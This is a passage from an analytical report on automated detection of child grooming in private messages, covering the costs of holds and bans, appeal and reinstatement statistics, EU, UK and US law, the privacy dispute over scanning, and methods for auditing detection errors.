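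A hold also becomes harder to justify the longer it lasts. The six-hour hold causes an innocent pair 2 units of harm, or a third of a unit an hour. There are about five innocent pairs for each real case, so every further hour must prevent about 1.7 units of harm per real case to be justified. The first hour may stop a child from sending an image. By the third day, the groomer may have found another way to reach the child, while an innocent coach still cannot tell a swimmer that training has moved.

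A company can keep pauses short by splitting the review into two steps. First, a moderator spends five minutes on each flag and decides only whether the pause should continue. With 5,930 flags, this takes about 494 hours. If the moderator confirms 90% of the real cases and 5% of the innocent ones, about 1,130 flags remain. A specialist then spends an hour on each of these, reads the full conversation and decides on any ban or report. The two steps take about 1,620 hours, compared with 5,930 if every flag received an hour. But the first step also ends the pause for 98 groomers, so the company should recheck some of the cleared cases and keep watching for new signals.

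The moderator may take the pause as a sign that the case is serious. To prevent this, the company can hide the pause until the moderator has recorded a first judgement.

A pause may cut off an adult the child relies on, so it should block only the flagged contact and show the child how to reach a helpline.

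## What appeal records show

When a moderator confirms a false flag, the innocent user usually has no recourse except to appeal. Companies publish some figures on appeals in EU child-safety cases, but most of these cases concern images, and the share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure of how many decisions were wrong.

### Child-safety appeals in the EU

The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), the review of voluntary scanning that includes Yubo's error rate, also lists users' complaints and their outcomes for 2023 and 2024. Snap has published similar figures for 2025. The reinstatement rates below are reinstatements divided by complaints.

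| Company and year | Complaints | Reinstated | Reinstatement rate | What the cases concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | about 254,500 | about 11,600 | 4.6% | Images and videos |
| Meta, 2024 | about 76,900 | about 1,800 | 2.3% | Images and videos |
| Google, 2023 | 297 | 10 | 3.4% | Accounts suspended over CSAM |
| Google, 2024 | 216 | 19 | 8.8% | Accounts suspended over CSAM |
| Yubo, 2023 | about 1,159 | about 50 | 4.3% | Suspended accounts, mostly for grooming or sexual exploitation |
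| Yubo, 2024 | 31 | 0 | 0% | Suspended accounts, mostly for grooming |
| Snap, 2025 | 12,246 | 1,012 | 8.3% | Images and videos |

LinkedIn received one complaint in 2023 and 2024 combined. Microsoft received none but reversed decisions on 34 items, so companies can find mistakes without an appeal.

Meta's *Processing under EU Regulation 2021/1232* (2025) explains that its 2024 figures cover only images and videos that hash matching found in unencrypted messages on Messenger and Instagram. The figures therefore do not show how Meta handles appeals about grooming.

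Only Yubo's figures include grooming, and its 2023 figures are rough. Yubo received 8,400 appeals worldwide that year. It estimated that 23% (1,932) came from the EU and that 60% concerned CSAM or grooming, which gives 1,159 EU appeals about CSAM or grooming. Yubo also estimated that 50 accounts were restored, but it doesn't make clear whether these came from the 1,159 appeals or from all 1,932.

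In 2024, Yubo identified 4,484 cases in the EU but received only 31 complaints. If its moderators were wrong in 1% of those cases, they acted against about 45 innocent users, more than the number who complained. None of the complaints succeeded, but 31 is too few to give a reliable success rate. Even if 9% of such appeals normally succeeded, all 31 would fail by chance about one time in 20.

Google's figures show that a successful appeal does not always mean a detection error. Its reviewers rejected a smaller share of the software's flags in 2024 than in 2023, yet the share of appeals that succeeded more than doubled. Google does not say why it restored the accounts. Some owners may have shown that hackers had sent the material. The European Commission concluded that it could not interpret the differences between companies, because the companies had shared too little about what users appealed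 and why accounts were restored.

All these rates are low compared with moderation in general. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users appealed to them. Hash matching makes fewer mistakes than most moderation, which could explain the low rates for images but not Yubo's, since its moderators mostly had to judge conversations.

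### How one reinstatement rate can fit very different services

Suppose three services each suspend 10,000 accounts for suspected grooming. On each service, 1,000 users appeal, and 40 of them, all innocent, get their accounts back.

| | Accurate decisions | Poor appeals | Discouraged users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent users suspended | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Innocent users who appeal | 50 | 500 | 50 |
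| Innocent users reinstated | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Innocent users still suspended | 60 | 960 | 960 |

The reinstatement rate is 4% on all three services. The first makes few mistakes and corrects most of those that users appeal. The second rejects 92% of the innocent people who appeal. The third handles appeals well, but 95% of its innocent users never file one.

Meta's method of dividing reversals by all actions would give 0.4% for each service, although the true share of wrongful suspensions is 1% on the first and 10% on the other two. The figure is a product of three shares:

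reversals / actions = share of actions that are wrong × share of innocent users who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

On the first service, this is 1% × 50% × 80% = 0.4%. The result equals the true error rate only if every innocent user appeals and wins, and otherwise it is too low. Meta's own figure for 2024 was 0.12%. If one in ten innocent users appealed and half of those appeals succeeded, the true error rate would be 2.4%, 20 times as high. Snap gets its figure of 8.3% by dividing by the number of appeals, and Meta's method would give 1.6%.

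Mistakes look even rarer when they are measured as a share of all content, most of which was never at risk of removal. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. If people produced 200 billion items, Meta could have wrongly removed almost 200 million of them.

The share of actions that users appeal hints at whether they are discouraged from appealing. Users appealed about 20% of Snap's actions in 2025 and 5% of Meta's in 2024. At Yubo, the share fell from roughly 15% in 2023 to 0.7% in 2024. Yubo doesn't explain the drop, which could reflect better decisions, a harder appeals process or a different way of counting.

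Some users say they could not appeal at all. *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) was the first case in which the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, considered a permanent account ban. More than 750 people sent comments. Many said that Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation content although they had never posted any. Others said they had received no explanation, had found no working way to appeal, or believed that software had also decided their appeal. Like the complaints to the BBC, these comments don't show how common the problems are, but reinstatement rates leave out anyone who could not file an appeal.

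A high rate isn't always good either, because a company could reach 100% by restoring every account whose owner appeals, including those of groomers. To find out which of the three invented services it resembles, a company would have to recheck a sample of the appeals it rejected and a sample of the suspensions that nobody appealed.

### Appeals to an outside body

People in the EU can also take a dispute to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body in Dublin that covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and a few other services. The centre's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) counts more than 24,000 complaints, of which 12,400 were eligible. The centre began accepting complaints about account suspensions in mid-2025, and these quickly became the largest group. Users sent more than 14,000 requests to review a suspension, and over 5,000 fell within the centre's scope.

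The centre could decide fewer than 150 of these on the evidence, and it overturned 35% of them. That percentage is a poor guide to the other cases, because the platforms determined which files the centre saw and may have sent those easiest to find or defend. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram suspensions. Platforms sometimes said they could not locate the content, and sometimes sent only the text of the user's profile. Thomas Hughes, the centre's chief executive, told Courthouse News that platforms often blame "operational limitations" (*Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system*).

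If a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may rule for the user by default. It did so 7,378 times, mostly in suspension cases, or in 72% of all its decisions. Users won 88% of their disputes if these defaults count as wins, and 59% of the cases that reviewers could examine. *EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals*, a Courthouse News article about the centre's previous report, led with a success rate above three in four, although nearly two-thirds of those wins were defaults.

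A default decision doesn't establish that the user is innocent, and the platform doesn't have to follow it. In a grooming case that is partly good, since an offender should not regain access to a child because a company failed to send a file. But an innocent user who wins by default may receive a written decision and no other remedy.

Appeals Centre Europe reports no results for child-safety cases, and many of them are outside its scope. Its *We're here to help* excludes disputes over accounts that a platform removed for sharing child sexual abuse material, and over decisions about an account's behaviour rather than its content. Its examples of such behaviour are bots and fake profiles, but a suspension based on how many children an adult contacts could also be excluded. The centre might accept some grooming cases, because its *Rules of Procedure* lists "Minor Safety" among the policies that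 users can dispute.

Even then, the centre's usual procedure would not suit them. In a suspension case, it asks for the last piece of content that broke the rules. One post may be enough to judge an accusation of hate speech, but a real groomer's last message might look harmless. In the invented case, the last message might be the cousin's request to keep the plan secret, which looks worse without the two weeks of messages before it.

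### Which parts of an appeal software could handle

Rerunning the detector on the same messages gives the same score, and even a better model would have no information about the surprise party. The user can explain, but a groomer can also claim to be a cousin, so someone has to check the claim, for instance by asking for proof of the family relationship.

The Oversight Board recommends that companies let users explain their appeals in writing, tell them what part automation played, and prioritize human review in borderline cases. Disputes over grooming will often be borderline.

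The number of appeals is not a convincing reason to let software reject them. If each of Snap's 12,246 appeals took an hour, the company would need about seven people working 1,800 hours a year. Five minutes may be enough for most images, and at that rate Meta's 254,500 appeals in 2023 would have needed about 12 people working the same hours. Large companies can afford these reviewers, but a small service may need to share trained reviewers with others.

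Software can still make those hours more productive by translating messages, collecting the full conversation and moving urgent appeals to the front of the queue. It can also detect when many appeals concern the same message or image. Meta already has an alert for unusually large clusters of matches, and a similar alert for appeals could reveal a faulty rule or a widely copied joke within hours. In grooming cases, though, a person should make the final decision on every appeal, because wrongly refusing one leaves an innocent user banned and wrongly granting one gives an offender access again.

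### Explaining a decision without exposing the child

In most appeals, the fairest notice is the most detailed one. In a grooming case, a full explanation would quote the conversation, name the signals that led to the flag and perhaps reveal that the child had reported the adult. An offender could use this information to punish the child and hide evidence. But if the notice mentions only "community standards", a cousin who was flagged for asking a child to keep a surprise party secret would not know to mention the party in his appeal.

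A company could state the category of violation, such as "private messages with a minor". If the cousin writes to only one child, he will know which conversation the company means. A coach who writes to 30 swimmers would not know which one, so the notice protects the children better but helps him less. The company could adjust the wording to the number of children an adult contacts, and send a fuller explanation once police have secured the evidence. It should use the same wording whether or not a child made a report, so that the notice never identifies who reported the adult.

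A reviewer who sees the full file can make up for some of what the notice leaves out. The reviewer could ask the cousin which minors he writes to and why, without quoting the messages. If he mentions the party, the reviewer can compare his answer with the messages. This works well for someone with a specific explanation, but less well for someone who has forgotten an ambiguous remark from months ago. The reviewer also still works for the company that made the decision.

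An independent body with confidential access to the file would solve that last problem. YouTube's dealings with Appeals Centre Europe suggest such access is possible. YouTube at first refused to share users' data without a privacy agreement, but the two later signed one and YouTube began sending content. A child's sexual conversations would need much stricter protection than a deleted video, including trained staff and secure systems. The user would also have to accept a decision based on evidence he cannot see.

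The Oversight Board's case offers a model for publishing such decisions. A man had posted threats against a journalist, and the Board agreed that Meta was right to ban him permanently. It explained its reasons at length but left out some details to avoid exposing the journalist to more harassment. It also heard from the journalist, who said that the man had stalked her offline and harassed her from several accounts. The five posts that Meta had referred to the Board did not show this. A body that reviews a grooming ban could also hear from the child, through a trained interviewer and without telling the adult what the child said.

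### Restoring the account but not the contact

Companies often treat an appeal as a choice between keeping the ban and lifting it. They could instead restore the adult's account but keep contact with the child blocked. The adult would regain access to photos, customers and conversations with other adults.

In the earlier example, a permanent ban prevented 200 units of harm if the suspicion was right and caused 300 if it was wrong. Suppose that blocking only the contact prevents 120 units and causes 20. The block is then better than full restoration if the probability of grooming is above 20/140, or 14%. The ban prevents 80 more units than the block if the suspicion is right but causes 280 more if it is wrong, so the ban is better than the block only if the probability is above 280/360, or 78%. If the reviewer's estimate after the appeal is between 14% and 78%, the company should restore the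 account but keep the contact blocked.

These limits depend on how likely the adult is to approach other children. If he is likely to, blocking one contact prevents less harm. If it prevents 60 units of harm instead of 120, the ban becomes the better choice above 67%. The company could also stop him from messaging any minor he is not already connected to. He could not tell from this restriction which child the case is about, as he could if the company blocked a single contact.

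Partial restoration could also solve the problem of default decisions. If a company misses its deadline or cannot produce the file, it could return the account but keep the user blocked from contacting the child until someone has reviewed the case properly. An innocent user would not lose a business because of the company's delay, and a groomer would not regain contact with a child because the company lost a file.

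The Oversight Board suggests a different middle option, a long but temporary suspension for very serious cases with mitigating circumstances. It criticises Meta for having nothing in very serious cases between a permanent ban and its ordinary strike system. For grooming, a time limit alone would be risky, because an offender can wait until it ends. A block on the contact should end only after a person has decided that it is safe.

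### Appeals by children

The company figures above cover users who objected to the removal of their own content or the suspension of their own account. They don't separately count complaints from children who lost contact with someone. Appeals Centre Europe requires users to be at least 16, and its rules cover content that a platform removed or left up, not conversations it cut off. The twelve-year-old in the invented case would have no way to ask for contact with her cousin to be restored.

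The child needs a way to appeal within the app, in simple language, that leads to a private conversation with a trained person. Her appeal should not depend on the suspected adult. If he is a groomer, he could tell her what to write, and she might defend him sincerely. It should not depend on a parent either, since a parent may oppose the friendship for other reasons or may be the suspected adult.

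France's national helpline, 3018, could be a model for helping children appeal, although it handles reports and requests to remove content rather than appeals. People can reach it by phone, email and chat, through its own app, and through a call button in Instagram's process for reporting harassment. e-Enfance (2026), the association that runs it, says handling a report takes 60 to 75 minutes on average, and about a quarter of cases in 2025 needed more than one contact. A child who wants to challenge a cut-off would need much the same help, including enough time for a second conversation.

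The helper could ask how the girl knows the man, whether they see each other offline and whether anyone told her to complain, then pass the answers to the reviewer who has the full file. The reviewer should consider her wishes but not decide the case on them alone, because a groomed child may badly want to be back in touch with the groomer. If the reviewer is still unsure about a swimming coach, the company could allow messages in a group that includes another adult from the club.

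The company should not tell the suspected adult that the child objected, or automatically alert the child's parents. It cannot promise the child complete secrecy, since the helper may have to inform the authorities if the child describes abuse. The helper should explain this before the child starts talking.

She also needs an answer much sooner than the 65 days Appeals Centre Europe takes on average. The company could give her appeal priority over appeals from adults who want their accounts back.

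## What the law demands and how an audit could measure errors

In the EU, a person must confirm suspected grooming in a private chat before a company reports it to the police. The same rules don't require this check before the company blocks an account. Companies must also publish how many false alarms their software raises, but not how many groomers it misses. An auditor can estimate how many bans are wrongful by checking a few hundred bans, but finding missed groomers takes other methods.

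### The EU's temporary rules for private messages

Since December 2020, EU rules on confidential communications have covered messaging apps, so companies need an exemption to scan private chats. Regulation 2021/1232 provided one until it expired on 3 April 2026. The European Commission wanted to extend it by two years, while the European Parliament wanted to narrow its scope and extend it only until August 2027. The talks failed on 16 March, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). Ten days later, Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, according to its *Child sexual abuse online* (2026).

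The proposal came back in July. Only an absolute majority could stop it at that stage, and its opponents fell short, according to the legal scholar Dreyer's *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control* (2026). EU governments gave final approval on 23 July, CP24 reports in *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026). Dreyer says most platforms had kept scanning in the meantime, in a legal grey area. The number of reports from those months is therefore poor evidence of what happens when scanning stops.

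The new regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), applies until 3 April 2028. It still covers software that looks for grooming in text, but excludes audio and all chats with end-to-end encryption. Parliament added the encryption exclusion in July, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* (2026). A company that scans for grooming must meet these conditions, among others:

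- The software uses only relevant indicators and objective risk factors, such as an age difference and the likely involvement of a child.
- The company assesses the privacy risks and consults the data protection authority first, although companies that were already scanning have eight months to catch up.
- A person confirms the suspicion before the company reports it.
- Users can complain to the company. If it blocks an account, it tells the user how to complain and how to go to the authority or a court.
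- Each year, the company publishes the number of grooming cases it identified, the complaints and their outcomes, and its false positives.

Software that scans text must also be "not able to deduce the substance of the content" and may only detect patterns that point to abuse. Newer detectors may find this condition hard to meet. A system like Sentinel, which measures how closely messages resemble known examples, could plausibly do so, but a language model that reads every chat and summarises the suspicious ones for a moderator probably could not. The regulation requires the Commission to request guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, and these may clarify what is allowed.

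The regulation also doesn't mention warnings to children. It permits scanning solely to detect and report grooming, and lets companies keep the data to block an account. It is unclear whether a company could scan private chats only to warn children, although warnings need the least certainty.

The yearly figures should become easier to compare, because the Commission must now prescribe a standard form. Companies previously calculated their error rates in incompatible ways. The Commission may divide the required figures into subcategories, so it could ask companies to report dismissed grooming flags, wrongful blocks and successful appeals separately. The first reports are due in early 2027, six months after the regulation took effect.

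But nobody has to publish an estimate of missed cases, so if a company raised its threshold for flagging, its report would show the drop in false positives but not the rise in missed cases.

### What the Digital Services Act and the GDPR add

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, gives users stronger rights, mainly over what they share publicly. Under Article 17, a company that removes content or suspends an account because content is illegal or breaks its rules must give the user its reasons. The notice must state the facts behind the decision, whether automation was used and how the user can object. It must be as specific as reasonably possible in the circumstances, which leaves some room for vaguer notices that protect a child in a grooming case.

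Article 20 requires platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the company may not decide a complaint solely by automated means. The rule covers users in the EU, so it did not protect Jasmine Ault, who lives in Toronto and whose appeal Meta refused within minutes. Even in the EU, the protection is limited because a supervisor does not have to read the whole conversation. Someone who approves a hundred automated rejections at a time could claim to be supervising them.

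Under Article 21, users can take a dispute to a certified outside body, such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose decisions do not bind the platform. The body normally has 90 days to decide and can take up to 180 in very complex cases. Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21. Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit, but only of services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

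Private messaging mostly falls outside these three articles. According to the act's preamble, email and private messaging services are not online platforms, because the sender chooses a limited number of recipients, but open channels and public groups can count as platforms. An app like Instagram has both public posts and private chats. If it bans a user's whole account over a private chat, the user also loses the public part, so there is a good argument that the complaint rules apply. That argument is much weaker if the app only blocks the chat.

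Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to private messages as well. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can make such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. A six-hour hold on one chat is probably not significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but the permanent loss of a business account probably is.

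In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court found that human involvement in Uber's deactivation of drivers it accused of fraud was little more than symbolic. That same year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a grooming score could count as an automated decision if moderators almost always follow it. A company that wants to prove otherwise would need to show how often its moderators overrule the software and what they read before deciding.

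These rights can help people whom child-protection software wrongly flags. In 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled against X after its software restricted the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher who had posted about the EU's proposed law on child abuse material. The court found that X had broken both the GDPR and the Digital Services Act. But Mekić had to sue to get a proper explanation, which few suspended users will do.

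### Britain and the United States

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, is not yet willing to require automated grooming detection, and the benchmark results support its caution. It proposed this in June 2025 but left it out of the final recommendations in its *Statement* of 16 November 2026. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ofcom has "a high degree of confidence" only in tools that detect abuse images and plans to consult on other harms in 2027.

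Companies can still use grooming detectors by choice. In May 2026, Snap, Meta and Roblox promised Ofcom stronger measures against grooming, including detection with AI (Ofcom, 2026). Britain's accuracy standards for detection tools came into force in September 2026. They apply to tools that Ofcom may one day order a company to use. That power covers child sexual exploitation and abuse as well as terrorism (Ofcom, 2025). Martin reports that, as of mid-November, Ofcom had not announced that any tool had met the standards.

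If Parliament approves the new rules, from February 2027 every platform that hosts users' content will have to permanently ban adults it discovers to be grooming children, with exceptions, including for victims. A mandatory ban makes a finding of grooming much more consequential. A moderator who is 70% sure may feel obliged to choose between a ban and no action, instead of restoring the account and keeping the contact blocked. Ofcom could prevent this by making clear that platforms can still use lesser measures when the evidence isn't strong enough for a ban.

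British law also imposes duties on services that favour the accused user. Services must run a complaints procedure, and Ofcom explains that companies may suspend or ban users only in line with their own terms of service. A clear rule against grooming would satisfy the second duty but would not make the software more accurate.

Since 7 April 2026, platforms have had to report child sexual exploitation and abuse content that they detect to Britain's National Crime Agency, according to ZwillGen's *New UK CSEA Reporting Rule Takes Effect For User-to-User Services* (2026). British services must report all such content, while foreign services must report only content with a British link. Companies don't have to search for it, or report again what they have already sent to NCMEC. The accuracy of the reports depends partly on when a company is considered to have "detected" grooming. If an unreviewed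 flag were enough, nearly all of the invented service's reports would be false.

US law requires companies to report grooming they know about but not to look for it. A company can report a chat that no employee has read, but police may work faster if someone has read it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that police had needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had matched to known abuse images but no employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have disagreed, so police in parts of the country might need a warrant to read a chat reported by software alone. Suspended users have no general federal right to an appeal, and a 1996 law known as Section 230 protects companies from most lawsuits over moderation.

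### The dispute over scanning everyone's messages

EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objects to scanning the messages of people nobody suspects. Its *Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?* (2026) calls this a disproportionate violation of everyone's confidentiality. A more accurate detector would not remove this objection, because even perfect software would have to search innocent people's chats. Dreyer adds that the EU's highest court has accepted mass surveillance by governments only under strict conditions, so the exemption lets private companies do what a government probably could not.

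EDRi also argues that the exemption gives companies only an illusion of legal certainty. The exemption lifts the ban on scanning under one law, but a company still needs a legal basis under the GDPR, and it is unclear what that could be. For this reason, EDRi says, the German government advised German companies not to scan. According to its preamble, the new regulation does not provide such a basis, which supports EDRi's main point.

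Supporters of scanning emphasise the children police might otherwise never find. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reports that Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, expressed grave concerns when the old exemption was about to expire and stressed how important the detected material is for investigations. The Commission has also pointed to a twelvefold rise in grooming reports in three years, CADE notes, though that number depends partly on how hard companies look. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection has responded to the objection about false positives by saying that institutions can design procedures to protect innocent people from them.

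Dreyer suggests less intrusive measures, such as ordering a company to disclose data when there is a concrete suspicion. This could work well once a child has told someone. But grooming often succeeds because the child trusts the adult and tells nobody. Targeted orders alone would miss these cases because no suspicion arises.

Narrowing the search to risky pairs of accounts would also reduce the intrusion. It would meet part of EDRi's objection, and it fits the regulation's emphasis on risk factors. But it depends on knowing users' ages reliably, and EDRi also worries about badly designed age-check requirements. The software would still scan the chats of people who had done nothing suspicious, such as a new swimming coach.

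Better error figures would help lawmakers judge how much protection scanning provides and how many innocent people it affects, but they cannot settle whether companies should be allowed to search private messages without suspicion.

### What published audits have examined

The first audits under the Digital Services Act appeared in late 2024. Under Article 37, auditors check whether a platform meets each of its obligations and give an overall opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. For instance, they must assess whether the complaints system works as Article 20 requires. The act does not require them to re-examine a sample of grooming bans and publish the share that were wrong.

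Auditors also examine how platforms assess and reduce serious risks. In *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, a summary of the first year's reports, Scott (2025) notes that platforms listed grooming and sextortion among the risks to their users. According to the summary, AI moderation "may both represent a risk factor and a mitigation measure". Regulators still depended largely on the companies to point out problems.

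An auditor could measure detection errors under the existing rules. For these audits, the Commission allows sampling and instructs auditors to consider particular groups, such as minors. But a yearly audit of public platforms will not cover many of the private chats where grooming takes place. The data protection authorities that supervise scanning under the temporary exemption could ask for similar tests there.

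### How many bans an auditor has to check

To estimate wrongful bans, auditors should draw a random sample from all bans for suspected grooming, including those that nobody appealed. Child-protection experts then judge each case again with the full conversation. If a share e of all bans is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of n bans is:

(1 − e)^n

If 1% of bans are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 300 is 4.9%. Auditors who check 300 bans and find no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, when a sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is 3 divided by the sample size.

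An audit with a small sample is cheap, but a company whose error rate is low enough can still fail it. The table shows the chance that a company with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass a test meant to show that its rate is below 1%.

| Bans checked | Most errors allowed | Chance that the company passes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 92% |

A single error among 300 bans raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%, so a company with few errors has good reason to pay for a larger sample. It should agree on the sample size before the audit starts, because the 95% confidence would no longer hold if it could keep adding cases until the result looked good.

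Bans, holds and police reports need separate samples. If a service imposes 100,000 holds and 1,000 bans, a random sample of 300 actions will contain only about three bans. Even if the auditors found no errors in that sample, they would know almost nothing about how often bans are wrong.

The same problem arises with languages and age groups. An overall error rate of 1% could hide a rate of 10% among speakers of a language that makes up 5% of cases. To reliably detect a difference between error rates of 1% and 3%, auditors would need about 770 cases from each group. For small groups, they may have to check every ban. Errors related to sexual orientation are harder to measure, because a company should not collect data on orientation just for an audit. Auditors could instead use test conversations that differ only in whether the couple is gay or straight.

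The experts who recheck the cases also make mistakes. If they recognise only 80% of wrongful bans, finding none among 300 bans supports an upper limit of about 1.25% on the rate of wrongful bans. To lower that limit to 1%, they would have to check 375 bans and still find none. Two experts should therefore judge each case separately, without seeing the software's score, the company's decision or each other's answer, and a third should settle disagreements. The auditors should also include conversations that the company never flagged, so that the experts don't assume everyone in the sample is guilty.

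If two experts each spend an hour per conversation, reviewing 300 bans takes 600 hours in total. That is a third of one person's working year, which a large platform can easily afford.

### How to find missed groomers

Random sampling is much less useful for missed cases because they are rare. On the invented service with 10 million chats, the detector misses 20 of 1,000 grooming cases. A random sample of 100,000 unflagged chats would contain about 0.2 missed cases on average, and there is an 82% chance it would contain none. At five minutes per chat, reading the sample would take more than 8,000 hours.

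Such a sample could still expose a very bad detector. If the auditors found no cases, they could conclude that the software had missed fewer than about 300, which would put its recall above 77%. That assumes the auditors recognise every case, even the subtlest ones, which the software probably missed. They would also have to read the private messages of 100,000 people whom nobody suspects. The EU regulation's preamble says companies should delete data immediately if they find no suspected abuse, so companies would struggle to justify keeping these chats for an audit.

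A risk-weighted sample concentrates on chats where missed cases are more likely. Suppose 50,000 unflagged chats have some warning sign, such as a child blocking an adult, and contain 15 of the 20 missed cases. A random sample of 10,000 of these chats would contain about three missed cases. Because the auditors read one chat in five, they would multiply by five and estimate about 15 in the whole group.

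This method finds more cases with a tenth of the reading, but auditors learn little from it about the other 9.9 million chats. Even if they read 10,000 of those and found nothing, almost 3,000 missed cases could remain. They should report the two results separately. They should also choose warning signs that the detector does not use, because otherwise they will repeat the software's search.

Planted test cases avoid the privacy problem. Child-protection experts write grooming conversations that develop in different ways, along with harmless ones that look similar, and auditors run them through test accounts that cannot reach real users. Because the auditors know which cases are grooming, they can check whether the software flagged them, after how many messages, and what the moderator did. If the system caught 270 of 300 planted grooming cases, its recall on them would be 90%, with a margin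 of about four percentage points either way.

That figure would apply only to the kinds of grooming the experts had written. The chats with decoys in the benchmarks have a similar weakness, and a company could also adjust its detector to do well on a familiar set. Auditors therefore need new cases every year. They must also keep planted cases from being reported to NCMEC or the police, because handling those reports would take time away from real children.

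Cases that come to light later provide a more realistic test. A child may tell a parent months after the contact, or police may find a chat on a suspect's phone. Auditors can then check whether the company's software had flagged the conversation. They should leave out cases that police discovered through the company's own report, since the software is certain to have flagged those.

With enough independent cases, auditors can estimate how many there were in total. Suppose the software led to 600 confirmed grooming cases, and police and parents separately discovered 100 on the same service, 60 of which were among the 600. The estimate is:

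total cases = cases found by software × cases found by others / cases found by both

This gives 600 × 100 / 60 = 1,000 cases, so the software found about 60%. With only 100 independent cases, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by counting how many of the animals they catch were marked in an earlier catch. The method assumes the two sources find cases independently. If parents and software both notice mainly the most blatant cases, the cases they find will overlap too much, and the software will look better than it is.

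### Testing what happens after a flag

A sample of decisions can miss failures in the steps between them, such as the Discord bug that kept cleared users banned. To find them, auditors should compare all the company's records. The records should show that a named reviewer confirmed each case before the company reported it to the police, and that no account a reviewer has cleared is still suspended. Software can run these comparisons every day at little cost.

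Auditors should also try to make the system skip the review. In a test copy of the service, they could shut down the review queue, let a hold expire or enter a decision to clear an account. The software should not send a report without a confirmation, however long the queue gets, and should lift a restriction as soon as a reviewer clears the account. Auditors should repeat these tests after each major update, because a change elsewhere in the software can break a step that worked before.

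The records will also show whether reviewers had enough time. If a moderator confirms a flag on a 2,000-message conversation after eight seconds, no person has meaningfully judged the case. A court could well regard such a review as symbolic, as the Amsterdam judges did with Uber's human review.

Time to reversal should run from the moment the restriction takes effect until the user has full access again on all the company's services. Starting the clock when the user appeals, as companies may prefer, leaves out the time before the user knew about the ban or found the appeal form. Companies should also count pending cases. Suppose a company wrongly suspends 100 people, restores 80 within a day and still hasn't restored the other 20 after two months. If it counts only completed reversals, everyone will appear to have got their account back within a day.

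To reconstruct a decision, auditors need a log of what the system and the reviewers knew at the time. It should record:

- the version of the detector, the score, the threshold and the signals behind the flag
- which messages the reviewer could see, and whether the score was visible
- each decision, who made it, when and for what reason
- when each restriction began and ended on every service
- the notice to the user, any appeal and its outcome

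The version matters because companies keep retraining their detectors. If auditors run last year's conversation through this year's software, they may get a different score and never learn why the company banned the user. The company should also prevent staff from changing old entries, so that nobody can add a missing confirmation after a complaint.

Such a log is dangerous because it links named people to suspicions of child abuse, many of them false. Under the EU regulation, companies may keep data about suspected cases for no more than 12 months, and only for listed purposes, which include reports, account blocks and users' complaints but not audits. The data protection authorities should clarify how auditors may use the records. A company may delete the oldest cases before its yearly audit, so auditors should draw their sample every month and keep only anonymous results after the 12-month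 deadline.
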